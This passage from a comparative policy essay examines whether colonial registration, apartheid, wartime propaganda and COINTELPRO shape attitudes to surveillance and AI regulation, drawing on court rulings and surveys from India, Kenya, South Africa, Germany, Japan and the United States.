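South Africa abolished the pass laws in 1986 and the Population Registration Act in 1991. But the Identification Act, which the democratic parliament passed in 1997, still requires people to give fingerprints for the population register.

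In all three countries, governments ended discrimination in registration more readily than they ended registration itself. This is a problem for the wariness hypothesis, which assumes that people whom a state has abused through registration will want less of it. People may instead want the state to register them on the same terms as everyone else, especially if they can't vote, travel or open a bank account without an identity card.

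### India's privacy judgment of 2017

Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, is the largest in the world. It gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a facial photograph. Weitzberg reports in *A Single Source of Truth* that it has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people since 2009. The number shows only that a person is who they claim to be, and doesn't prove citizenship or confer any benefits.

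K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012. The government argued that the Indian constitution did not guarantee a right to privacy, citing Supreme Court rulings from 1954 and 1962 on police searches and surveillance. On 24 August 2017, nine judges of the court ruled unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. The state can restrict it only through a law that has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means.

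The lead opinion reviewed the debates of the assembly that wrote India's constitution in the late 1940s. Some members wanted to protect people's homes and letters from the state, but others objected that this would make police work harder, and the assembly left the protection out. The British had jailed many of these members for opposing colonial rule, so the omission suggests that experience of colonial abuse is not enough to produce strong limits on the state.

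The judges dealt more directly with an abuse by independent India. From 1975 to 1977 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency and jailed her opponents without trial. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that these detainees could not challenge their detention in court, a decision that the 2017 judgment expressly overruled.

### The Aadhaar judgment of 2018

On 26 September 2018 five judges ruled on Aadhaar itself. The petitioners argued that linking one number to so many services would let the state track people throughout their lives. They also said people whose fingerprints failed to match were losing food rations. The government replied that Aadhaar stopped fraud and helped poor people receive what the state owed them.

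The court upheld the system by four votes to one. The majority thought Aadhaar collected little information, and it weighed the loss of privacy against the dignity of people who depend on welfare. The state could therefore require the number for welfare payments and income tax. But the court struck down rules that made people link it to bank accounts and mobile phones, and it stopped private companies from demanding it under a contract. It also cut how long the authorities could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months.

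Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented. He considered the whole act unconstitutional because the government had passed it as a money bill, which let it bypass the upper house of parliament. He also thought that linking databases would allow the state to profile people.

Campaigners against Aadhaar have pointed out that Gandhi resisted compulsory fingerprinting a century earlier. Yet in the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, neither the majority nor the dissent based its conclusion on colonial registration. Parliament later let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agrees, and in January 2025 the government allowed other private companies to apply for access.

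India's Supreme Court relied on the history of colonial registration in a case about prisons. In October 2024 it struck down rules that divided work by caste and treated some communities as born criminals, and it traced this treatment to the Criminal Tribes Act. The link was easy to show because officials were still applying a colonial label to the same groups. Police software trained on old arrest records could single out these communities again, since police have watched them more closely than others for 150 years.

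### Kenya's Huduma Namba

In 2018 Kenya's parliament approved a central population database and a number for every resident, called Huduma Namba ("service number"). Weitzberg reports that the government modelled the system loosely on Aadhaar. The law allowed officials to collect fingerprints, iris patterns, DNA and the coordinates of people's homes. A minister threatened to cut off the phones of people who did not register. The government claimed to have enrolled 36 million people, but a spokesman later acknowledged that officials had turned away about one in ten applicants for lack of an identity card or birth certificate.

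The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights organisations challenged the law. Many Kenyan Nubians trace their descent to soldiers whom the British recruited in Sudan. Independence in 1963 did not directly settle their citizenship, according to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2022), and for a long time the government treated them as foreigners. Like people from some border regions, many have had to prove to a vetting committee that they are Kenyan before getting an identity card. They feared that a system built on existing identity cards would shut them out of healthcare, education and other services.

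One of their expert witnesses, Anand Venkatanarayanan, had already given evidence against Aadhaar in India, and he called the Kenyan and Indian systems similar in function and architecture. He explained that age, illness and manual work change people's fingerprints, so software can only look for a close match. Someone whose prints have changed can register twice if officials require too close a match, but a looser requirement may cause the system to reject a new applicant as already registered.

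The High Court of Kenya decided the case, *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others*, on 30 January 2020. It struck down the collection of DNA and location coordinates. The government could continue with the rest only after it enacted comprehensive rules for the system. India's court had been more lenient on this point. Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System* notes that the Indian judges merely impressed on the government the need for strong data protection.

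The Kenyan judges rejected the claim of discrimination. They reasoned that the new law treated everyone alike and that the vetting rules came from a different law, which nobody had challenged in this case. They also found the evidence unconvincing. A retired police officer of Nubian descent testified that he could not replace his lost identity card, but the judges noted that he had waited 46 years to apply.

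Colonial registration had little part in this reasoning. Neither the court's summary of its findings nor its outline of the Nubian Rights Forum's case mentions the kipande. One of the forum's witnesses said that Nubians had received documents like other Kenyans until the 1990s, and linked the later trouble to a land dispute and the 1998 bombing of the American embassy. But in a 2021 petition to the National Assembly of Kenya, Nubian residents of Kibra in Nairobi traced the discrimination to the British government's failure to recognise their community. The two accounts are compatible if colonial rule left the Nubians' status uncertain and later governments exploited the uncertainty.

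Kenya's government announced in November 2020 that it would issue the new identity cards. In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the High Court quashed that decision because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data, as the Data Protection Act of 2019 requires. The government had collected the data before the act existed, but the judge ruled that the act still applied because the constitution already protected privacy. He based his decision on the constitution and the act, and did not rely on colonial history.

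During the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election, attackers used identity cards to find members of rival ethnic groups. The violence led to a national reconciliation process and, 47 years after independence, to the 2010 constitution, whose Article 31 protects privacy.

After winning the presidency in 2022, William Ruto replaced Huduma Namba with a similar system called Maisha Namba ("life number"). He also announced an end to vetting committees. But under the 2024 guidelines, a local chief still had to identify applicants from border areas and some cities, and the intelligence service had to screen them. Weitzberg describes the chiefs as a remnant of colonial rule, when the British governed rural areas through them. Their continuing role may matter more to a Nubian or Somali applicant than anything in the new database. The civil society group Haki na Sheria has challenged Maisha Namba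 in court on grounds similar to those in the 2020 case.

### South Africa's ruling on interception

South Africa's main case concerned phone calls, but the rules it set also affect AI, which can search huge numbers of intercepted messages. The journalist Sam Sole learned that the state had tapped his phone when a transcript of one of his calls with a prosecutor appeared in court papers. He and his organisation, amaBhungane, challenged the 2002 interception law.

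On 4 February 2021 the Constitutional Court found the law unconstitutional for several reasons. The state never had to tell people that it had watched them, even after the investigation was over. The law did not sufficiently protect the independence of the judge who approved interceptions, who heard only the state's side. The law also had too few rules on how officials should store and use the data, and did not adequately protect journalists and lawyers. The court gave parliament three years to correct the law. In the meantime, the state normally had to inform people within 90 days after an interception ended.

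The court also found that the state had no legal basis for bulk interception, in which an intelligence centre collected cross-border internet traffic and searched it for keywords. As in Germany, the ruling led to a law that regulates the practice. The president signed it in March 2025.

Apartheid influenced the amaBhungane case through the constitution. Apartheid's security police tapped phones and opened letters, and the constitution of 1996 expressly protects the privacy of communications. The Constitutional Court had already held in 1998, in a case about inspectors who searched a doctor's surgery, that generations of privacy violations had left officials with habits that the new Bill of Rights did not allow. But amaBhungane complained about a law that a democratic parliament had passed and an interception that took place under a democratic government.

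Of the three constitutions, only South Africa's both followed directly after the abuse and included a right to privacy from the start. India's drafters had also just left an abusive system, but they wrote in the 1940s, before computers made privacy a common subject for constitutions. A constitution's date may therefore matter as much as the country's past, as it did in Europe.

### Data protection and AI policy today

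None of the three countries has a general AI law, and none has banned police from using live facial recognition. All three have data protection laws, but each law makes exceptions for the state.

| | India | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Act of 2023, with detailed rules since November 2025 | Act of 2019 | Act of 2013, enforceable since July 2021 |
| Exceptions for the state | Government can exempt any agency for reasons such as security or public order | National security and public interest | National security and crime, if other laws contain adequate safeguards |
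| AI policy | Guidelines of November 2025 | Strategy of March 2025 | Draft of April 2026, withdrawn the same month |

India's exemption is the widest. The government can remove an agency from the data protection act entirely by issuing a notice. The act also lets the state use people's data to provide subsidies and other benefits without asking for their consent each time, while companies usually need consent and risk large fines. If colonial rule had made Indian lawmakers especially wary of state power, we would expect the act to be stricter with the state.

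India's AI guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now, on the grounds that existing laws can deal with most harms. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They also recommend building AI services on public digital systems such as Aadhaar, so they treat this biometric database mainly as an asset.

Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 stresses local infrastructure and control over data. A Senate bill, partly modelled on the EU AI Act, went further and set out four levels of risk (Capital FM, *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems*, 2026). But a Senate committee rejected it in October 2026 because it worried that harsh penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). The committee also wanted Kenya to have a national policy before it passed a law (Whitehead,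 *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026).

Neither objection concerns surveillance, and the Kenyan government has also had other priorities. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the government's plan as an AI bill and tighter cybercrime law. Cybercrime laws usually give the police more power.

South Africa published a draft AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, after the news site News24 found that its reference list contained academic sources that did not exist. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the sources did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, thought someone had probably included AI-generated citations, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*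 (2026), he says the failure damaged the draft's credibility.

The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy. The new version may be looser: *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the national government now plans to issue guidelines and let individual sectors write their own strategies. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the redraft should reach the cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that. Careless use of AI has so far affected South Africa's AI policy more visibly than the memory of the pass laws, and the delay had nothing to do with apartheid.

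### Data colonialism

Some critics think that the main colonial danger now comes from technology companies. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make the best-known version of this argument in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They call the new system "data colonialism" and compare it with the old one in four respects:

- **Taking resources.** Colonial powers took land, minerals and labour as if they were free for the taking. Companies treat information about people's daily lives in the same way.
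- **Unequal relations.** Companies set the terms, and people can accept them or go without the service. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service with the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it.
- **Unequal benefits.** Most of the profit goes to a few companies in a few countries.
- **Justifying ideas.** Colonisers spoke of civilisation and progress, while companies speak of connection and personal service.

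They also argue that colonial wealth helped make industrial capitalism possible, and that data could do the same for a new form of capitalism in which companies profit from every part of life.

AI companies seem to fit this description well, since they train models on text and pictures from all over the world and own the result. They also rely on cheap labour in former colonies. In 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling violent and sexual text to make OpenAI's models safer.

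An obvious objection is that colonial powers killed, enslaved and expelled people, while social networks do not use such violence to gain users. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the huge scale on which colonialism seized resources, not its violence. But for many Africans and Indians, violence defined colonial rule. Calling both the pass laws and targeted advertising colonial may make the pass laws seem less serious.

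Data also differ from land because a company can copy a person's data without taking them away. The harm comes from what the company can then do, such as raise a price or refuse a loan, and ordinary data protection and competition law can deal with much of this.

Companies also collect data from Americans and Europeans. Couldry and Mejias accept this and regard it as a new feature of data colonialism, but then the theory doesn't explain why a Kenyan should object more than a Canadian. The argument about cheap labour is more specific to poorer countries, although it resembles older complaints about clothing factories and doesn't depend on data.

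Weitzberg argues that Huduma Namba does not fit the theory easily either. The French company Idemia supplied the registration equipment and the German company Muehlbauer printed the cards, but the Kenyan government wanted the system to strengthen its own control and make up for the poor records it had inherited. The colonial state had registered men mainly as workers and ignored much of the population, while Huduma Namba was meant to include everyone. It was also modelled mainly on India's system, and Kenya's later system drew on advice from Pakistan, another former British colony.

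### Foreign companies or the national state

Blaming colonial abuse on foreigners could make people wary of foreign companies and powers while they still trust their own government. This would explain how India can have both a strong memory of colonial rule and the highest trust in its own AI regulation of any country in the Pew survey.

Some Indian evidence is consistent with the idea that colonial experience shapes attitudes to regulation. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, recalled Gandhi's movement against political colonisation and called for a new one against "data colonisation". He wanted Indians, not global corporations, to control Indian data. Ambani's company owns India's largest mobile network and competes with some of those corporations, so he had a commercial reason to say this. A month later the government published a draft policy that treated Indians' data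 as a national resource.

However, India's strongest action against foreign technology was aimed at a country that never colonised it. In June 2020, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, shortly after Chinese troops had killed 20 Indian soldiers at the border. High trust in government may also have causes unrelated to memories of British rule, such as satisfaction with the current leadership or with the payments that reach people through Aadhaar.

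Kenya fits less well, because activists there have used the same law against both a foreign company and their own government. In 2023 Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. The government suspended the project within days. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the data, partly because it had not properly assessed the risks first. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group that brought the case, had also won the 2021 ruling against the government's Huduma Namba digital ID scheme on the same ground.

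The Kenyan government's behaviour was less consistent. It stopped a foreign cryptocurrency company from collecting Kenyans' biometric data in August 2023 and launched its own new identity system that November. Officials may have thought that a state has a better reason to identify people than a cryptocurrency company does.

Kenyans who talk about the kipande usually connect it with the national identity card, even if they support digital identity. An opinion piece in The Standard calls the kipande a "tool of exploitation" but still urges Kenyans to accept modern identification. Drawing on this history, the writer Nanjala Nyabola criticises the government for building Huduma Namba on "a history of exclusion". In the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's account of her talk, she also asks why British companies sell digital identity systems abroad when Britain has rejected them at home.

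In South Africa the distinction between foreign and national abuse is harder to make. The apartheid government was South African, although most of the population had no vote, and the British company ICL and the American company IBM supplied computers for its population registers. South Africans therefore have reasons to distrust both the state and the companies that sell to it.

In these examples, people draw different conclusions from the colonial past, depending largely on their position. Ministers and the owners of large Indian companies cite that past against foreigners and old British laws, while minorities and civil rights groups cite it against the state that vets them. Researchers could test whether the wider public reacts in either way by asking Indians, Kenyans and South Africans about the same fingerprint database and randomly varying whether their government, a local company or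 a foreign one would run it.

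## Wartime propaganda and rules on AI-made content

Propaganda is about what a state tells people, so memories of it are most relevant to laws on deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures, recordings or videos that show real people doing or saying things they never did. Those memories could make people want such laws or distrust the officials who would enforce them.

Germany, Japan and the United States all had government propaganda agencies during a world war, and they have since made very different rules about speech. The wariness hypothesis assumes that people came to see the propaganda as abuse, but evidence from Nazi Germany suggests that some people believed it.

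### What Nazi propaganda left behind

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) examines how radio affected support for the Nazis. Reception varied around the country, partly because of terrain and the position of transmitters, so the study could compare similar places where people could and could not easily listen. The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, but support grew more slowly in places with radio, which broadcast political news that favoured the democratic government.

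Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took over the broadcasts. In an earlier version of their study, Adena and colleagues report that one month of Nazi radio eliminated the whole difference. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues also found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had long been common, and backfired where it had been rare.

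Radio therefore helped whoever controlled it. Franz von Papen's government brought the stations under full state control in 1932, which made it easy for the Nazis to take them over a few months later. Critics of Saxony's police law made the same argument in 2026 when they asked who would control its AI tools after the next election.

*Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines whether the indoctrination had effects that outlasted the regime, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 Germans answered seven questions about Jews. Sokol (2015) reports that 17% of all respondents thought Jews were to blame for their fate and 21% wanted to deny them equal rights. Committed antisemites, who gave extreme answers to many of the questions, were two to three times as common among people who had grown up under the Nazis as in the whole population.

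Old age can't explain this, because even older people were less antisemitic. The war could have hardened children's attitudes, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth think schools were probably more effective than radio or cinema.

So half a century of democracy had not undone what some Germans learned as children. People who still believe what a dictatorship taught them have no reason to want protection from similar messages. The youngest of this generation are now in their late eighties, so their beliefs can have little effect on German opinion about deepfakes. But those beliefs may help to explain why post-war German law restricts what citizens say as well as what the state says.

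### Germany: independent broadcasters and banned speech

After 1945 the Western Allies set up regional public broadcasters meant to be independent of the government. West Germany's constitution protected free expression and banned censorship. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from creating a federally controlled television channel. In 2014 the court ruled that politicians and officials could hold at most a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national public broadcaster.

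Germany's 1949 constitution allows limits on speech. In 1960, after a wave of antisemitic vandalism, parliament strengthened the offence of inciting hatred against part of the population. In 1994 it explicitly made Holocaust denial a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Both laws responded to events of the time, but the ban on Holocaust denial is hard to explain without the Nazi past.

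Germany also has special penalties for defaming politicians. *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article by the American free speech group FIRE, cites the editor of a far-right outlet who shared a fake picture of the interior minister holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of speech". A local court gave him a seven-month suspended sentence, and he appealed. Germany can therefore prosecute people for some political fakes, including ones that mock the government, without a law on AI.

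### Japan: a ban on censorship

Japan's government set up the Cabinet Information Bureau in December 1940 to control the press, radio and film. It pushed newspapers to merge and told editors what they could print. Official announcements hid the scale of defeats such as the Battle of Midway.

Article 21 of Japan's 1947 constitution guarantees free expression and bans censorship, but it is weak evidence of what the Japanese themselves learned from wartime propaganda. American occupation officials wrote the constitution's first draft, and the occupation censored Japanese newspapers until 1949 and even forbade them to mention the censorship.

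Japan's treatment of broadcasting is better evidence of its own choices. In 1950, still under occupation, it created an independent commission to license radio stations. The government abolished the commission in 1952, soon after the occupation ended, and a ministry has licensed broadcasters ever since. In 2016 the responsible minister, Sanae Takaichi, said the government could take stations off the air if they repeatedly broke the rule on political fairness. She became prime minister in 2025. German courts would be very unlikely to accept such a power, though governments in both countries had used radio for propaganda.

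Japan has generally been reluctant to punish speech. The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, dates the country's first national law against hate speech to 2016. The law condemns such speech but sets no penalty. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024* (2024) reports that Japan blocks no websites.

### The United States: war prosecutions and the Smith–Mundt Act

President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, days after the United States entered the First World War. It produced films, posters and press stories, and its 75,000 volunteers gave short patriotic speeches in cinemas. It closed in 1919. The government also prosecuted about 2,000 people under wartime laws against disloyal speech.

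The original Smith–Mundt Act of 1948 only authorised the State Department to spread information abroad, though it is often described as a reaction to government propaganda. An academic writing in the Columbia Journalism Review found no concern in the 1948 debate about the effect of the department's broadcasts on Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*, Congress did not explicitly ban their distribution at home until 1972. A 1985 amendment also barred the government from using money meant for these programmes to influence American opinion.

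The ban came more than 50 years after Wilson's committee closed, and its supporters had other concerns. Columbia Journalism Review (2013) links it to 1950s fears that communists had infiltrated the broadcasters. Edward Zorinsky, the senator behind the 1985 amendment, contrasted the United States with the Soviet Union, where domestic propaganda was a main government activity.

In 2012 Congress voted to lift the ban on distributing the programmes in the United States, partly because anyone could already find them on the internet. The U.S. Agency for Global Media's *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization* explains that American stations have been able to request its programmes since July 2013. Congress kept the rule against using the agency's money to influence American opinion.

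The prosecutions influenced American law much more than the propaganda did. Reason's *Survey*, an article in a libertarian magazine, describes how the prosecutions led Supreme Court justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis to write the dissents that modern free speech law is based on. In 1927 Brandeis argued that the usual remedy for false speech is more speech, and American judges now use that argument against laws on deepfakes.

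### Labels, advice and bans

The three countries' main rules on AI-made content differ in both form and strictness.

| | Germany | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | State laws on elections |
| Political deepfakes | Users of AI must label them | No duty to label | Most of these states require labels; Minnesota, Texas and Maryland ban some deepfakes |
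| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None | Vary by state |
| Satire | A less intrusive label is enough | No specific rule | Varies by state |

Under the EU rules, companies that make AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the output. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers, unless they do it for purely personal reasons. This duty covers public authorities, with an exception for criminal investigations. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a label if nobody has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the digital omnibus proposed giving companies more time to add the marks to the output of existing systems.

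The same rules apply in Sweden, so they can't show that Germany's past made the country stricter. An older treaty between the German states is more revealing. Since 2020 it has required labels on automated social media accounts that pose as people. The states' media regulators enforce it, and they are independent of the government for the same reason the public broadcasters are.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, directs the government to support AI and investigate cases in which it violates people's rights. The government can then give companies guidance, but it can't fine them under the act. *Japan's Evolving AI Governance*, by the consultancy GR Japan, describes this as an approach that favours innovation. Other laws penalise some misuse of AI. For instance, publishing false information about a candidate to stop them winning an election can lead to up to four years in prison,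 whether or not AI was used.

Japan may adopt stricter AI rules. The Miami Herald's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* reports that the ruling party asked the government in April 2026 to consider penalties. The party said it was worried about deepfakes and copyright, which have little to do with the wartime Cabinet Information Bureau.

The United States had no federal law on AI-made political advertisements as of June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counts 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect. Courts have permanently blocked such laws in two more states, California and Hawaii.

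### American courts and deepfake laws

California's law let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez held that the law treated speech differently based on its content. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. According to MLex's *California law prohibiting deceptive election communications enjoined by US judge* (2025), Mendez had serious concerns about deepfakes but thought the remedy was counter-speech and fact-checking, much as Brandeis had argued.

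The ruling also makes it legally risky to require labels. California exempted satire that carried a disclaimer, but AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* reports that the court found this requirement unconstitutional too, because the disclaimer obscured the joke. The EU's rules avoid some of this conflict by letting satirists label their work in a way that doesn't spoil it.

Judges have not blocked every law, or always for the same reason:

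- **California.** Mendez struck down a second law, which made platforms remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a complaint. The Pew Research Center explains that it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.
- **Minnesota.** A federal appeals court left the state's ban in force in February 2026, but mainly because the politician who challenged it had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).
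- **Montana.** The state required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-made content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In September 2026 a judge stopped officials from enforcing the law against one former legislator and his political committee, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

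States have continued to legislate. The Vermont legislature's records on a bill to label deceptive election content include a copy of the California ruling. State and Federal Communications (2026) reports that the bill became law and applies within 90 days of an election.

Elected politicians in the United States have been quite willing to restrict political deepfakes, but judges have blocked some of the restrictions using a doctrine that grew out of state abuse during the First World War. This resembles Germany's experience with police data, although the United States has never had a dictatorship.

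### What the public wants

Large majorities in Germany and the United States want action against deepfakes. In a German poll for the campaign group Campact, 67% said platforms should block uploads of manipulated AI content, according to osna.fm's *Survey Shows German Public Demands Strict Action Against AI Deepfakes and Misinformation*. In an American survey, 81% wanted platforms to be required to remove unauthorised deepfakes and 84% wanted labels on AI-made posts (Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*). The questions differ too much to show which public wants stricter rules.

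The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed 33 countries in October 2024. The United States ranked ninth in overall support for free speech, Germany 15th and Japan 20th. But no more than 38% of people in any country accepted political deepfakes. The American figure was 21.5%, according to Reason, although American courts protect this kind of speech.

The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that 29% of Americans and 15% of Germans thought users should be free to post offensive content to criticise certain groups. In a separate pair of surveys, with about 1,800 people in each country, Americans were more supportive than Germans of adjusting AI systems to make their answers safer and less biased. If Germany's past made its people readier to restrict speech, these surveys do not show a similar effect on their attitudes to AI.

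People in Japan seem less worried about AI-made fakes than people elsewhere. Across eight countries, 84% were concerned about them, but the Reuters Institute found that concern about such online problems was about 15 points lower in Japan. Only 22% of people there thought politicians paid too little attention to AI-made fakes, compared with an average of 38%. Memories of wartime propaganda have evidently not made the Japanese unusually anxious about AI-made fakes.

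### Who should decide

The past may have more influence on whom people trust to set the rules. *What Do People Want?* (Ejaz, 2024) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the same eight countries, including a question on whether the government or the companies should have more responsibility for deciding what content is allowed on generative AI services.

| Country | Government | Companies | Don't know |
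|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| United States | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Germany | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| Spain | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Average of all eight countries | 39% | 48% | 13% |

Since the average was 39%, support for government rules in the other four countries (Argentina, Brazil, Japan and South Korea) must have averaged about 34%. So the two countries without a dictatorship in the last century were the most willing to let the government decide. This is some of the better survey evidence for a legacy of dictatorship, and it fits Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which Brazilians preferred rules written by firms.

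Attitudes to the technology could explain the pattern equally well. People in Germany, Britain and the United States also had the least favourable views of generative AI's effect on society, and people who like a product may be happier to let its makers write the rules. The gap between Germany and the United States is also small enough to be due to chance, and the survey forced people to choose between governments and companies. The survey by The Future of Free Speech also offered regulation by both, which was the most popular answer in every country except Taiwan.

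Americans also worry that the government would misuse the rules many of them want. Reason reports that 53% supported government regulation of AI-made speech. In a 2025 poll of American voters, 81% were concerned that officials would use rules on AI-made election content to suppress criticism, according to FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025).

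Past propaganda does not predict how strictly a country regulates AI-made content, since Germany and Japan both had extreme wartime propaganda and now have very different rules. It is a somewhat better predictor of which institutions can stop the government from controlling speech. Germany gives much of this power to independent broadcasters and regulators, and the United States gives it to judges. Japan is an exception because its ministries license broadcasters and advise AI companies directly.

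These institutions also differ in how well they restrain a government's own messages. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1977 that the government may not campaign for re-election with public money, and that ruling would also apply to an AI-made video. American rules are weaker. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of an arrested protester, altered to make her appear to be crying. State election laws did not cover it, and the federal ban on government propaganda has mostly applied to messages that hide their official source.

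## The United States and Britain: distrust without a dictatorship

The United States and Britain are long-standing democracies. If their people and lawmakers distrust state surveillance as much as those of former dictatorships do, a history of dictatorship isn't needed to explain that distrust. But both states have abused their citizens. The FBI secretly harassed American political groups until 1971, and British undercover police spied on more than 1,000 political groups from 1968 onwards, in some cases by starting sexual relationships with activists. The two countries can therefore show how people view state surveillance after abuse by a democratic government, but not how they view it where there has been no abuse.

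### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a set of secret FBI operations that began in 1956. It first targeted the American Communist Party, and later the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black political groups and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked and spread rumours that loyal group members were informers. In a related campaign in 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from his hotel rooms with an anonymous letter that he understood as telling him to kill himself.

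In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended COINTELPRO the next month. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had also spied on opponents of the Vietnam War at home. The Senate responded in January 1975 by creating a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, to investigate the intelligence agencies.

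The Church Committee's final report, published in April 1976, found that FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and had once listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams. Presidents of both parties had used the agencies in this way since the 1930s.

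Some of the FBI's methods, such as damaging people's careers, resembled the Stasi's. The great difference was that a congressional committee could expose the FBI while many of those responsible were still in office.

### What the laws of the 1970s left open

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974. Watergate was the more immediate cause, as President Nixon had resigned that August over his part in covering up a break-in at his opponents' offices. The Church Committee's findings can't have prompted the act, because the committee was set up a few weeks after it passed. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 was largely a response to the committee.

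| Law | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Lets people see and correct federal records about them; limits how agencies share records or keep them on political activity | Doesn't cover local police or most companies; agencies can share data for a "routine use" and exempt many police and CIA files |
| FISA of 1978 | Requires an order from a special court for wiretaps inside the country to gather foreign intelligence | Doesn't cover most surveillance abroad and doesn't explicitly regulate data that agencies buy |

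Later governments widened the gaps. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, describes how the NSA collected records of virtually every American phone call for nearly a decade. The agency relied on a law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that covered only "relevant" records.

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. According to the ACLU and CDT, it now has nearly 300,000 targets. The government also keeps Americans' messages with these targets, and analysts can search them without a warrant. In 2022 the FISA court found that the FBI had repeatedly broken the rules for such searches, and the people it had looked up included political donors.

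Agencies can also buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company, but the Defense Intelligence Agency says that this narrow ruling doesn't apply to purchases. According to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), civil liberties groups have long argued that buying such data violates the constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, while the government has argued that the purchases break no laws.

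AI makes bought data much more revealing. A file with the movements of thousands of phones may contain no names, but software can match each trail to a home, a workplace and social media accounts. *Burglaries, Assassinations, and Mind Control* (Barry, 2026) is an interview with two scholars of surveillance for the fiftieth anniversary of the Church Committee's report. It includes the complaint that the government still spies on people for their political beliefs, and can now collect data on a much larger scale.

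### Black and Muslim Americans

Black political groups were among COINTELPRO's main targets, and after 2001 the New York police sent informers and plain-clothes officers into mosques, cafés and Muslim student groups. A police commander later testified that the unit that mapped Muslim neighbourhoods had produced no leads in six years. If state abuse makes people wary, Black and Muslim Americans should be warier than other Americans, who live under the same federal laws.

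The best available figures fit this prediction. In a 2019 Pew survey, 43% of Black adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 61% of white adults. This gap of 18 percentage points is larger than most differences between countries with and without a past dictatorship.

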